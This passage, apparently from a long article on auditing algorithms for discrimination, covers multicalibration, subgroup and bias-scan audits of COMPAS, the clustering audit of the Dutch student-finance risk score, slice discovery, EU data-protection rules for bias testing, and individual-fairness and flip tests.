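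This doesn't work if the errors cancel out. If 80% of younger men and older women repaid, and 20% of younger women and older men did, all four groups in the family would have a 50% repayment rate and the method would stop immediately. To find the errors, the family would have to include combinations of sex and age.

Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap, so the process eventually stops if it ignores violations below a set size. To use the corrected model on new applicants, the software has to save each correction as a rule and apply the rules in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains.

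Multicalibration needs more data than estimating weighted gaps in selection rates. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many examples. The number of groups has a much smaller effect on how many are needed. The paper also shows that measuring an existing model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model, which is a problem for outside auditors.

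A multicalibrated model can also be unjust. If Rotterdam's investigators had looked harder for violations among migrant mothers, the records would have overstated that group's risk, and the correction method would have made the predictions match the records. The method can remove errors the model introduces, but not errors already in the recorded outcomes.

### When the correction adds anything

A flexible model trained in the ordinary way may already be close to multicalibrated, because correcting consistently wrong predictions for any group would improve its accuracy. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, on some benchmarks, Hansen and colleagues (2024) got better multicalibration from ordinary methods that adjust everyone's scores with a single curve than from setting data aside for group-by-group corrections. A likely reason is that the data set aside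 can't be used to train the original model.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) partly agrees. In some of its tests, the uncorrected model had little error to correct, but further correction generally helped. A developer should therefore compare the corrected model with one trained in the ordinary way on all the data. Otherwise, an apparent benefit may come only from starting with a weaker model.

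The largest known deployment is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which developers name the attributes to protect but don't have to specify the groups. It uses gradient boosting to train decision trees on those attributes and on the original model's predictions. The trees find regions of the data where the predictions are too high or too low and adjust those predictions. Because each round of corrections can create new errors, the method repeats the process on the corrected predictions until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

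Meta uses it in hundreds of models, which make more than a million predictions a second. In live experiments, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all scores with one curve, for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal system, it reduced overall prediction error for 89% and improved calibration for 86%.

These figures show that correcting many regions at once can work at very large scale without sacrificing accuracy. They don't show how much any protected group benefited, because they measure performance across all users. The safeguards against overfitting limit what the method can do for small groups. The program stops if another round of corrections would make predictions worse on average, even if that round would help a few people. It also doesn't create a separate correction for a region whose total information is below a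 set minimum. Each person adds *p*(1 − *p*) to that total, where *p* is the predicted probability, so if the minimum were 20, a region would need 80 people with predictions of 50%, or about 2,000 with predictions of 1%.

### What a calibrated score tells one person

Even very broad multicalibration leaves open what a score means for an individual. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises the common claim that calibration within racial groups makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives everyone in eight equally large groups a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk. These are the actual risks:

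| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by every combination of the two, but not by sex. For Emily, a white woman aged 20, her score corresponds to a risk of 80% if we consider her race or age, 67.5% if we consider her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't determine which group to use. Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group.

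Hu's argument shows that calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment of individuals, but multicalibration is still useful. If an algorithm were also calibrated for women, it couldn't give Emily's group and the other three groups of women a score of 8 when their average risk is 67.5%. Any remaining errors would have to occur within narrower groups or cancel out across them. Each group added to the family limits these errors further, but those narrower groups are the ones that matter for diffuse bias.

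### Whether size weighting abandons small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues, who proposed the optimist's and pessimist's tests, object that weighting gaps by group size lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points multiplied by the group's share of the population is below 0.01. The following table shows the largest gap that the tolerance permits.

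| Group's share of the population | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points |
| 0.1% | no limit |

Larger groups can also lose protection. If a model selects half of all applicants, no group's selection rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 50 percentage points, so the model could reject everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the population and still pass the test.

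Their second complaint is that the measure discourages companies from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a certain minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the 70-point gap counts as 0.007 and the model passes. If the company collects more data until the minority makes up 20%, the same gap counts as 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in the paper) and the model fails. The figure would actually be about 0.11, because overall accuracy would fall as the minority's share grew, but the model would still fail by a wide margin.

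Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on increasing fractions of a small group's records. On two datasets, the weighted gap rose for every small group they examined, and on two others it rose for nearly all of them, at least at first. When they added data from the whole population instead, the gap stayed about the same or fell.

The second result suggests a remedy. Kearns and colleagues define a group's weight as its share of the population, not its share of the records a company has collected. An auditor who takes that share from a census or a complete list of applicants can therefore collect extra data on a minority without changing its weight. The extra records would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

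The first objection is harder to answer, because the minority's true share may be below 1%. Kearns and colleagues reply that some allowance for size is necessary because auditors can't reliably estimate the rate of a tiny group. That is correct, but it doesn't justify this much weighting. Like New York's 2% rule, the weighting is flawed because it depends on a group's share instead of its number of members. In an audit of a million people, a group with a 0.5% share has 5,000 members, enough to measure its selection rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

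An auditor can instead divide each group's gap by its standard error. Tax and colleagues use a similar measure for multicalibration. The next table compares the two approaches when an auditor tests all 59,048 groups defined by ten attributes, using data on a million applicants, half of whom the model selects. The tolerance of 0.0012 is about the lowest that the data can support for every group at once, and 4.9 standard errors is the equivalent cut-off after a Bonferroni correction.

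| Group's share | Members | Gap that exceeds a tolerance of 0.0012 | Gap that exceeds 4.9 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 12 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | none possible | 7.8 points |

Dividing by the standard error still allows larger gaps for smaller groups, but only by as much as the uncertainty requires. It can't detect a gap for the ten older single mothers, because the cut-off for a group of ten would be 78 points and the largest possible gap is 50.

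A broader rule might help small groups if the model treats many of them badly in the same way. Suppose that, out of 10,000 decisions, 200 separate groups of ten people are each missing five approvals. Each group's product is only 0.0005, but together they are missing 1,000 approvals, a product of 0.1. A conjunction can't describe them all unless they share some attribute value that sets them apart. A linear rule might, for example by counting how many unusual traits each person has. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because they identify one clearly defined group, whereas a linear rule can combine parts of several. Combining groups makes a linear rule harder to interpret, but it also lets an audit detect disadvantages spread over many small groups. Either way, the auditor must have recorded the relevant attributes and chosen a family of rules that contains a suitable one.

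## Searching for disadvantaged groups that nobody has named

A subgroup audit covers only groups that its chosen rules can describe, usually in terms of protected attributes. But people can share a disadvantage for other reasons, such as having moved recently or playing a screening game in an unusual way. Several methods search more widely. Bias scan searches all the recorded characteristics for people whose outcomes don't match a model's predictions. Clustering groups similar people, then compares how the model treats each cluster. Slice discovery does something similar with photos and text, which have no columns for age or sex.

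### How bias scan works

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) defines a group by choosing one or more values of each characteristic, such as "under 25 or over 60, renting, with any level of education". A characteristic with five values allows 31 choices. Four such characteristics give about 924,000 groups, and a fifth raises the number to almost 29 million.

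Each group gets a score for how badly the predictions fit it. The score measures how much better the data would fit if the predicted odds for everyone in group *S* were multiplied by the same number, *q*:

$$\mathrm{score}(S) = \max_q\left[\log(q)\sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S}\log(1 - p_i + q\,p_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives each of 100 defendants a 50% chance of reoffending, but 30 reoffend. The predicted odds are 1 and the observed odds are 30/70, so the best *q* is 0.43 and the score is 8.2. If the group has 10 defendants and 3 reoffend, the gap is the same but the score is 0.8.

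To avoid scoring every group, the program improves one group step by step:

1. Start with a random group.
2. Pick one characteristic and leave the rest of the group's definition unchanged.
3. Find the choice of values for that characteristic that gives the highest score. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the program has to test only about five of the 31 choices.
4. Repeat with the other characteristics until the score stops rising.

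The result may not be the worst group overall, so the program repeats the process from many random starting points.

Among a million groups, the worst will look bad by chance even if the model is perfect. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate new outcomes as if every predicted probability were correct, so the outcome for someone with a 50% prediction is a coin toss. They run the whole search on each simulated dataset and record the highest score. If the highest score in the real data is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, it is significant at the 5% level. This accounts for multiple testing because each simulated score also comes from a full search.

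Searching more groups still makes a given bias harder to establish. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, calculated a score that chance will exceed at most 5% of the time in a large dataset. With *M* distinct combinations of characteristics in the data, it is about

$$0.202M + 0.86\sqrt{M}$$

The threshold is 29 for 100 combinations and 567 for the 2,592 combinations in the European example. A group with a predicted rate of 50% and a true rate of 30% would need about 350 members to reach the first threshold and 6,900 to reach the second. These thresholds are cautious, and simulation can produce lower ones. But a group of ten with predictions of 50% cannot score above 6.9, even if the outcome occurs for none of them.

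### What the scans found in COMPAS

Zhang and Neill converted the COMPAS risk scores of 6,172 defendants into probabilities of reoffending and scanned them. The first scan showed that the scores gave too little weight to earlier offences. After correcting for this, they scanned again and found the last two groups in this table:

| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
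| No earlier offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| More than five earlier offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with misdemeanours who had a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The last group had a score of 16.0, and a score that high would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. COMPAS may well overestimate the risk of women charged with minor offences, but it is hard to see why it would do so at COMPAS scores of 6 and not at 5 or 7. The search probably selected the scores at which women happened to reoffend least, which would inflate the 17-point gap.

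Bias scan can detect some diffuse biases by combining weak signals from related groups. Zhang and Neill tested this by adding a bias against 100 people to artificial data. When all 100 shared one combination of two or three characteristics, a lasso regression found the bias more often than the scan. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. The scan's advantage depends on the combinations being related, because a single group definition has to cover them.

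The scan found no significant racial bias in COMPAS, because it compares predictions with outcomes and COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. A later version, described in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023), can also compare error rates. The auditor names one protected class, such as Black defendants. The program then estimates how the model would treat each member if membership made no difference, using data on people outside the class and giving more weight to those who most resemble its members. It searches for the subgroup whose actual treatment differs most from these estimates, and repeats the search on shuffled data to judge whether the result is more than chance.

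Among Black defendants, men were the worst-affected subgroup. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44% of Black men and 19% of other men high-risk. This 25-point gap is only slightly larger than the 22-point gap for Black defendants of both sexes, so a test of race alone would have revealed most of it. COMPAS looked calibrated for defendants under and over 25, but among men with five or fewer earlier offences, older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores.

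### How the clustering tool works

Bias scan looks directly for groups with bad results. Clustering starts with similarity instead. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit offers a free tool that does this, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The auditor chooses a measure of treatment, such as whether the model labelled a person high-risk. The tool then works as follows:

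1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which treatment varies most.
3. Split it into two sets of similar people. For characteristics such as type of education, similarity means having more values in common.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough, then return to step 2.
5. Assign people from a separate part of the data to the finished clusters, and test whether treatment differs between them.

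The tool uses the model's treatment of people to choose which cluster to split next, but not to decide where to split it. If a model penalises ten people who are otherwise unlike one another, the tool will probably put them in different clusters. It works best when the people a model disadvantages are also similar in most recorded characteristics.

### The audit of the Dutch student-finance score

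Holstege and colleagues tested the tool on a case where the disparity was already known. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk score to help decide whose living arrangements to check. More than 350,000 students received a score.

The score was calculated using a simple set of rules written by people. The rules gave more points to younger students and those who lived near their parents, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. A score of 60 or more counted as high-risk. A 19-year-old who lived seven kilometres from their parents scored 78 in the lowest level of vocational education and 52 at university.

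None of these inputs records origin, but an earlier audit found that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. In 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

The new audit covered 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. In the main analysis, the researchers clustered 214,599 students from 2014 by education, age and distance from their parents. They used 80% of the data to form the clusters and the rest to test them. They then estimated the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster, using the shares Statistics Netherlands had supplied for each combination of the three characteristics.

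| Cluster | Students | Labelled high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in treatment persisted in the test data, where the score labelled 49% of the last cluster high-risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. The 2019 data produced two clusters with a similar pattern. In one, the score labelled 46% of students high-risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, those figures were 17% and 14%.

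The clusters therefore matched the known disparity, but this was an easy test. The tool grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so large differences between clusters were almost inevitable. Anyone with the scoring table could have worked out that vocational students living near their parents got more points. The tool also couldn't show that the pattern was related to migration. Showing this required the figures from Statistics Netherlands, which covered groups and not individuals.

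The clusters also describe the affected students only roughly. The researchers estimate that about a third of the students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster and about half in the middle one. If background made no difference within each cluster, the score would have labelled about 28% of these students high-risk, compared with 18% of the others. That disparity is serious but much smaller than the gap between 50% and 3%.

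The clustering could not have found small groups, because the researchers considered no minimum cluster size below 5,000 students for 2014 or 1,000 for 2019. The audit shows that clustering can point towards indirect discrimination against a large group, but it provides no evidence that clustering can find diffuse bias.

### Slice discovery in images and text

Photos and paragraphs don't come with a list of characteristics, so slice discovery uses a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for clusters, or "slices", in which the model makes many mistakes. A person examines each slice and tries to describe what its members have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

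Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are right. They showed slices of photos to 15 computer science students, who wrote 180 descriptions of where an object-recognition model failed. Some slices came from two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of the model's mistakes. The researchers then gathered new photos that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

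| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. The researchers could check 136 of the descriptions, and about half of those were wrong.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the photos in a slice looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 photos shown fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the slices from the two algorithms. This is probably because the algorithms select photos the model got wrong. Twenty missed stop signs in snow look like a pattern, but a student can't tell from them how many snowy stop signs the model recognised. Students also saw different patterns in the same photos, and the three who described each slice all agreed on only a quarter of the slices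 from the two algorithms.

Many newer tools use AI to find the pattern or describe it. *GH-ESD* (2025), for example, combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a smaller model that can interpret images. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that a description from a separate AI model may not identify why the original model failed, and may add biases of its own. Their method works only on models that first identify concepts, such as dark skin, and then use them to make a diagnosis. Changing one concept at a time reveals which ones cause the mistakes, but the method misses any problem that none of the model's concepts captures.

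Few evaluations check whether people reach correct conclusions. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), for example, four practitioners said which of two tools they preferred. Benchmarks can also mislead. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined a public benchmark with 886 test cases and found that the model did better than average on some of the supposed problem slices.

### Checking what a search finds

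The best protection against false alarms is to check the groups on data that the search didn't use. When Zhang and Neill held out half of their data, the bias in the groups they had found was usually smaller in the held-out half, but in the same direction. This check works well for large groups, such as the high-risk cluster in the student data, which had 6,914 members in the held-out fifth. For a group of 50, a held-out fifth will contain only about ten members, too few to confirm anything but an extreme disparity. To confirm a smaller one, the auditor would have to wait for more cases.

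Even a confirmed difference may have no clear meaning. Clusters depend on which characteristics the auditor includes and how the program measures similarity, so another reasonable choice could produce different groups. Holstege and colleagues treat their tool as a starting point for experts, who can recognise that living near one's parents is related to migration background. The slice experiment suggests that expert review also needs checking. Reviewers should write their descriptions independently, and someone should test each description on new cases, including those the model got right.

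A difference may also be justified. EU law permits a rule that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Students who live close to their parents might really be more likely to misreport their address. DUO had confirmed results for only 3,179 of the students in the audit, and it used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. Checking a random sample of students would have given better evidence.

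Causal methods are meant to test for unfair treatment by comparing people who differ only in the protected attribute. Boxer and colleagues come closest to this, although their method can adjust only for recorded characteristics and depends on accurate estimates. The result also depends on which characteristics the auditor holds constant. Two Dutch students with the same education, age and distance from their parents got practically the same DUO score, whatever their background. A comparison that held all three constant would find almost no effect of migration background, even though the government had apologised for indirect discrimination. The auditor therefore has to decide which characteristics are legitimate reasons for different treatment before using the comparison to judge fairness.

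### Whether a statistical group deserves protection

A search may find a group with a real and unjustified disadvantage whose members share only a way of scrolling through a website. Wachter (2022) calls such groups "algorithmic groups" in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, but others depend on mouse movements or pixels and have no name. Anti-discrimination law in Europe and North America generally protects algorithmic groups only if they closely match a group the law already protects, as DUO's high-risk students did.

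Wachter accepts that algorithmic groups don't fit the usual reasons for protection. Most have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and a computer doesn't regard their members as inferior. But those members can lose the same things as victims of traditional discrimination, including access to jobs, loans and education. Wachter thinks anti-discrimination law exists largely to protect this access and people's freedom to plan their lives.

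Decisions based on race are legally suspect partly because people can't change their race. Wachter argues that algorithms create characteristics that are just as fixed in practice, and calls this artificial immutability. Applicants can't improve their chances if they don't know what the model measures, if its rules keep changing, or if it tracks something involuntary such as eye movements. Wachter cites Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders that considered whether applicants used capital letters. Wachter proposes that criteria should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and demonstrably, or at least intuitively, related to the decision.

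Wachter reports that other scholars see less of a problem. Some argue that arbitrary decisions by private companies are not discrimination, and may even be fairer because they ignore race and sex. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that judging people by statistics doesn't violate a right to be treated as an individual. Using statistics may mean some people are treated worse than they deserve, but statistics may be more accurate than personal judgement, and investigating everyone individually is expensive. Alexander objects to making employers and lenders ignore accurate statistics to remedy injustices they didn't cause.

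Diffuse bias is unjustified by definition, so it can't be defended as accurate statistics. Arbitrary decisions are easier to defend when each company makes its own, because someone whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to another. Applying elsewhere helps much less if many employers rely on the same vendor, as they did with pymetrics.

Wachter's theory has a gap too. People can't control their natural talents either, yet Wachter accepts that universities may select for intelligence. Lack of control is therefore a reason to demand a justification, but it doesn't determine whether the justification is good enough. The law could instead require companies to show that their criteria are related to the decision, whoever is affected, which would be more practical than adding thousands of protected groups. Ten older single mothers could then challenge an unfounded penalty without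 first proving that they form a group. Wachter notes that anti-discrimination law doesn't currently give people a right to rational decisions.

### What EU law allows

Algorithm Audit built its tool partly because auditors often lack data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, tightly restricts the use of such data, though it treats age and sex as less sensitive. The original AI Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, if they needed the data to detect and correct bias.

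The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened this exception. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both developers and users of other AI systems. All of them may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and they must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
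- They limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.
- They record why they needed the data.

The student-finance audit shows when sensitive data might meet the first condition. Clustering without sensitive data found a disadvantaged group but couldn't connect that group to migration. But the exception applies only to AI, so a handwritten scoring table like DUO's may not qualify.

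The ban on sharing makes small groups harder to study. A hundred employers that use the same model could not simply pool their applicants' ethnic data to measure how it treats people with a rare combination of traits. They might be able to share anonymous totals, as Statistics Netherlands did, but totals for very small groups can identify people. Statistics Netherlands doesn't publish results for groups of fewer than ten. Deleting the data after a correction also makes it harder to check later whether the correction worked.

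In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly defined, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the law in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data.

For now, the law mostly permits bias testing without requiring it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to check training data for bias. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm A&O Shearman had reported during the negotiations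 that both the Parliament and the Council supported these dates. The new permission for organisations that only use AI, or that develop lower-risk systems, explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

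## Comparing similar individuals instead of groups

If auditors keep dividing people into smaller groups, they eventually reach groups of one. A selection rate means little for one person, but an auditor can still compare that person's treatment with that of similar people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formalized this idea as individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome.

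The resolution limit doesn't apply to this kind of test. An auditor who can run the model needs only two records to expose a violation, however rare the people they describe. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that under every definition of this type, a finite amount of evidence should be enough to expose any unfairness. Showing that a model has no violations is much harder. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no sample of people can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair in a population.

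### Two loan applicants

The definition compares two distances. The first, *d*(*x*, *y*), measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. The second, *D*, measures how differently the model treats them. If *M*(*x*) stands for person *x*'s chances of each outcome, the model must satisfy

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

for every pair. When the only outcomes are approval and rejection, *D* can simply be the difference between two people's chances of approval. The condition limits how fast the output can change as the inputs change.

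Suppose Ben earns €42,000 a year and Ana earns €40,000. Both have repaid every earlier loan, but Ana moved house last month. A bank's model gives Ben an 80% chance of approval and Ana 60%, so *D* is 0.20. The verdict depends on the measure of similarity:

| What counts as a difference | Distance between Ana and Ben | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Income (0.05 for every €2,000) | 0.05 | unfair |
| Income, plus 0.10 for a recent move | 0.15 | unfair |
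| Income, plus 0.20 for a recent move | 0.25 | fair |

The rows have the same model and applicants, and differ only in how good a reason a recent move is for lowering someone's chances.

If a similarity measure treats any two people as completely different, with a distance of 1, every model passes. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that detailed data make such a measure easy to construct, since no two people have the same face or fingerprints. If the measure instead treats everyone as identical, a model passes only if it gives everyone the same chance.

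Decisions based on a threshold can also violate the condition, even if the scores themselves satisfy it. If a bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the model decide partly at random, so that those two applicants would have a 49% and a 51% chance of approval, but few banks would want to explain a partly random decision to a customer.

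### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the measure of similarity between individuals, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Buyl and De Bie object that an unbiased measure would be as hard to build as a fair model, because anyone who had the measure could use it to build the model.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, shows that bias can enter through the similarity measure. One imaginary university treats Black and white applicants with equal records as different, because racism on campus and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. Another treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because Black students have less access to test preparation. Both universities can satisfy the condition that similar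 applicants be treated similarly. We need a view about what is fair before we can choose between their measures.

This shows that similar treatment is not a complete definition of fairness, but the measure can still be useful. If the bank had to publish the measure, Ana could see that a recent move counted against her and dispute that. Group tests also depend on moral choices, including which groups to compare.

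Several researchers have tried to learn the similarity measure from people's judgements instead of writing it down. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can't say exactly how similar two people are, but can more easily identify pairs of people who are equally deserving, and that a program can learn from a sample of those pairs. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a human judge who knows the subject and has no explicit biases. Fleisher replies that people also have biases they aren't aware of. Averaging many judgements removes errors in different directions, but not a prejudice that most of the judges share.

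In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten people judge the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data, without showing them the defendants' race. The judges' agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents whether particular gaps in risk scores were acceptable for similar defendants. The typical respondent's limit was about 4 percentage points in the Black panel and 6 in the white panel. A 5-point gap would therefore be unfair by the Black panel's standard but fair by the white panel's, although the difference between the panels may be due to chance.

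Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 people pairs of defendants whom a formula rated as highly similar but a model had labelled differently, one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. In one pair, both defendants had 15 earlier arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. If the formula matched people's sense of similarity, participants should have called the different labels unfair. When participants saw only criminal histories, they called the labels fair 54% of the time. Also showing race, sex or age made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend that a similarity measure consider age and sex but ignore race. That recommendation must have a basis other than the votes, such as the legal arguments they give for including age. They also note that no US statute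 or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice.

### How an individually fair model can disadvantage a group

Agreeing on a measure doesn't guarantee that a model will treat groups well. Räz's argument has five steps:

1. Individual fairness limits the gap between two people's scores, but not how high or low the scores are.
2. If a model satisfies the condition, it will still satisfy it after any change that never widens a gap between two scores.
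3. Lowering everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and everyone above 0.5 by 0.1, never widens a gap.
4. If one group has more of its members throughout that range than another group, and both have the same share above it, this change lowers the average score of the group concentrated in the range by more.
5. A model can therefore remain individually fair while a change to its scores puts one group at a disadvantage.

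The effect can be large. Suppose each person's score is their chance of approval. In group A, 50 people have a score of 0.8 and 50 have a score of 0.2, while all 100 people in group B have a score of 0.5. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%. A developer then reduces every score above 0.5 to 0.5. No two people's scores are further apart than before, but group A's approval rate falls to 35% while group B's stays at 50%. The impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

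Räz also describes a change that reverses the order of scores within a range. Less suitable members of a group then rank above more suitable ones, and their poor results could later seem to justify discrimination against the whole group.

These changes work only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and they usually reduce accuracy somewhat. The harm can be unintentional. Räz suggests that a developer might compress part of the scale while rescaling scores or sorting people into risk bands. A test of selection rates would reveal the gap if each group had 100 members, but if group A had only ten, neither that test nor a test of individual fairness would reveal it.

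Shah's experiment with COMPAS data shows that a model can meet the condition without changing its decisions. The model's original scores violated the panels' standards in 22% of the sampled comparisons. Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.8 became 0.53 and 0.2 became 0.47. This removed the violations but left every decision at a threshold of 0.5 the same. The scores became less informative, and a standard measure of their error rose from 0.211 to 0.244.

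Dwork and colleagues had already seen that their condition might not protect a group. In one of their examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores. Half of all people with low scores belong to the minority. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an offensive advertisement, which would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else, while still treating people with similar credit the same way. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups are close together under the chosen measure of similarity.

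They suggest that a developer either require equal selection rates as well and relax the comparisons between members of different groups, or change the similarity measure so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. Fleisher also recommends combining individual and group tests, and Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two don't fundamentally conflict. All these remedies help groups that somebody has named, but they do little for a dozen people with an unusual combination of traits, because no group test covers them.

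### The flip test

A flip test avoids most of the argument about similarity by comparing a person's record with an altered copy. The auditor changes one attribute, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. The Rotterdam journalists changed the person's recorded sex, and résumé tests of language models change the applicant's name.

But if the output stays the same, the model may still be unfair. Take the earlier example of 300 yes/no variables, each true for 55% of group A and 45% of group B. Suppose a model doesn't use group membership but deducts 0.2 points for every true answer. Members of A average 165 true answers and members of B average 135, so A's average score is 6 points lower. Changing a person's recorded group doesn't affect their score, and changing any one of the 300 variables moves it by 0.2 points, which an auditor would probably ignore.

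An auditor could instead change many variables at once, but this can produce people who couldn't exist. If the auditor sets all 300 answers to "no", the copy has a count of zero. Counts in group B typically vary by about 9 around their average of 135, so nobody in B is close to this copy. A realistic copy would need about 30 changes, and nothing in the data determines which 30. Even a single change can produce an impossible person. If an auditor changed only a Rotterdam mother's sex to male, the copy would be a man with a recorded age at first childbirth. An auditor can learn little about how a model treats real people from its response to such a record.

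One way to choose the changes is to build a causal model of how race or sex affects everything else in the record, but the results then depend on how accurate that model is. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses matching instead. It pairs each woman with a realistic male counterpart, keeping the total difference within the pairs as small as possible. It then counts the pairs in which the model being tested treats the two people differently.

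They tested it on an artificial hiring model that considered work experience and hair length. The model's training method was designed to equalise hiring rates, and the model hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Yet among 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model had raised women's hiring rate by rewarding long hair, which did not help women with short hair.

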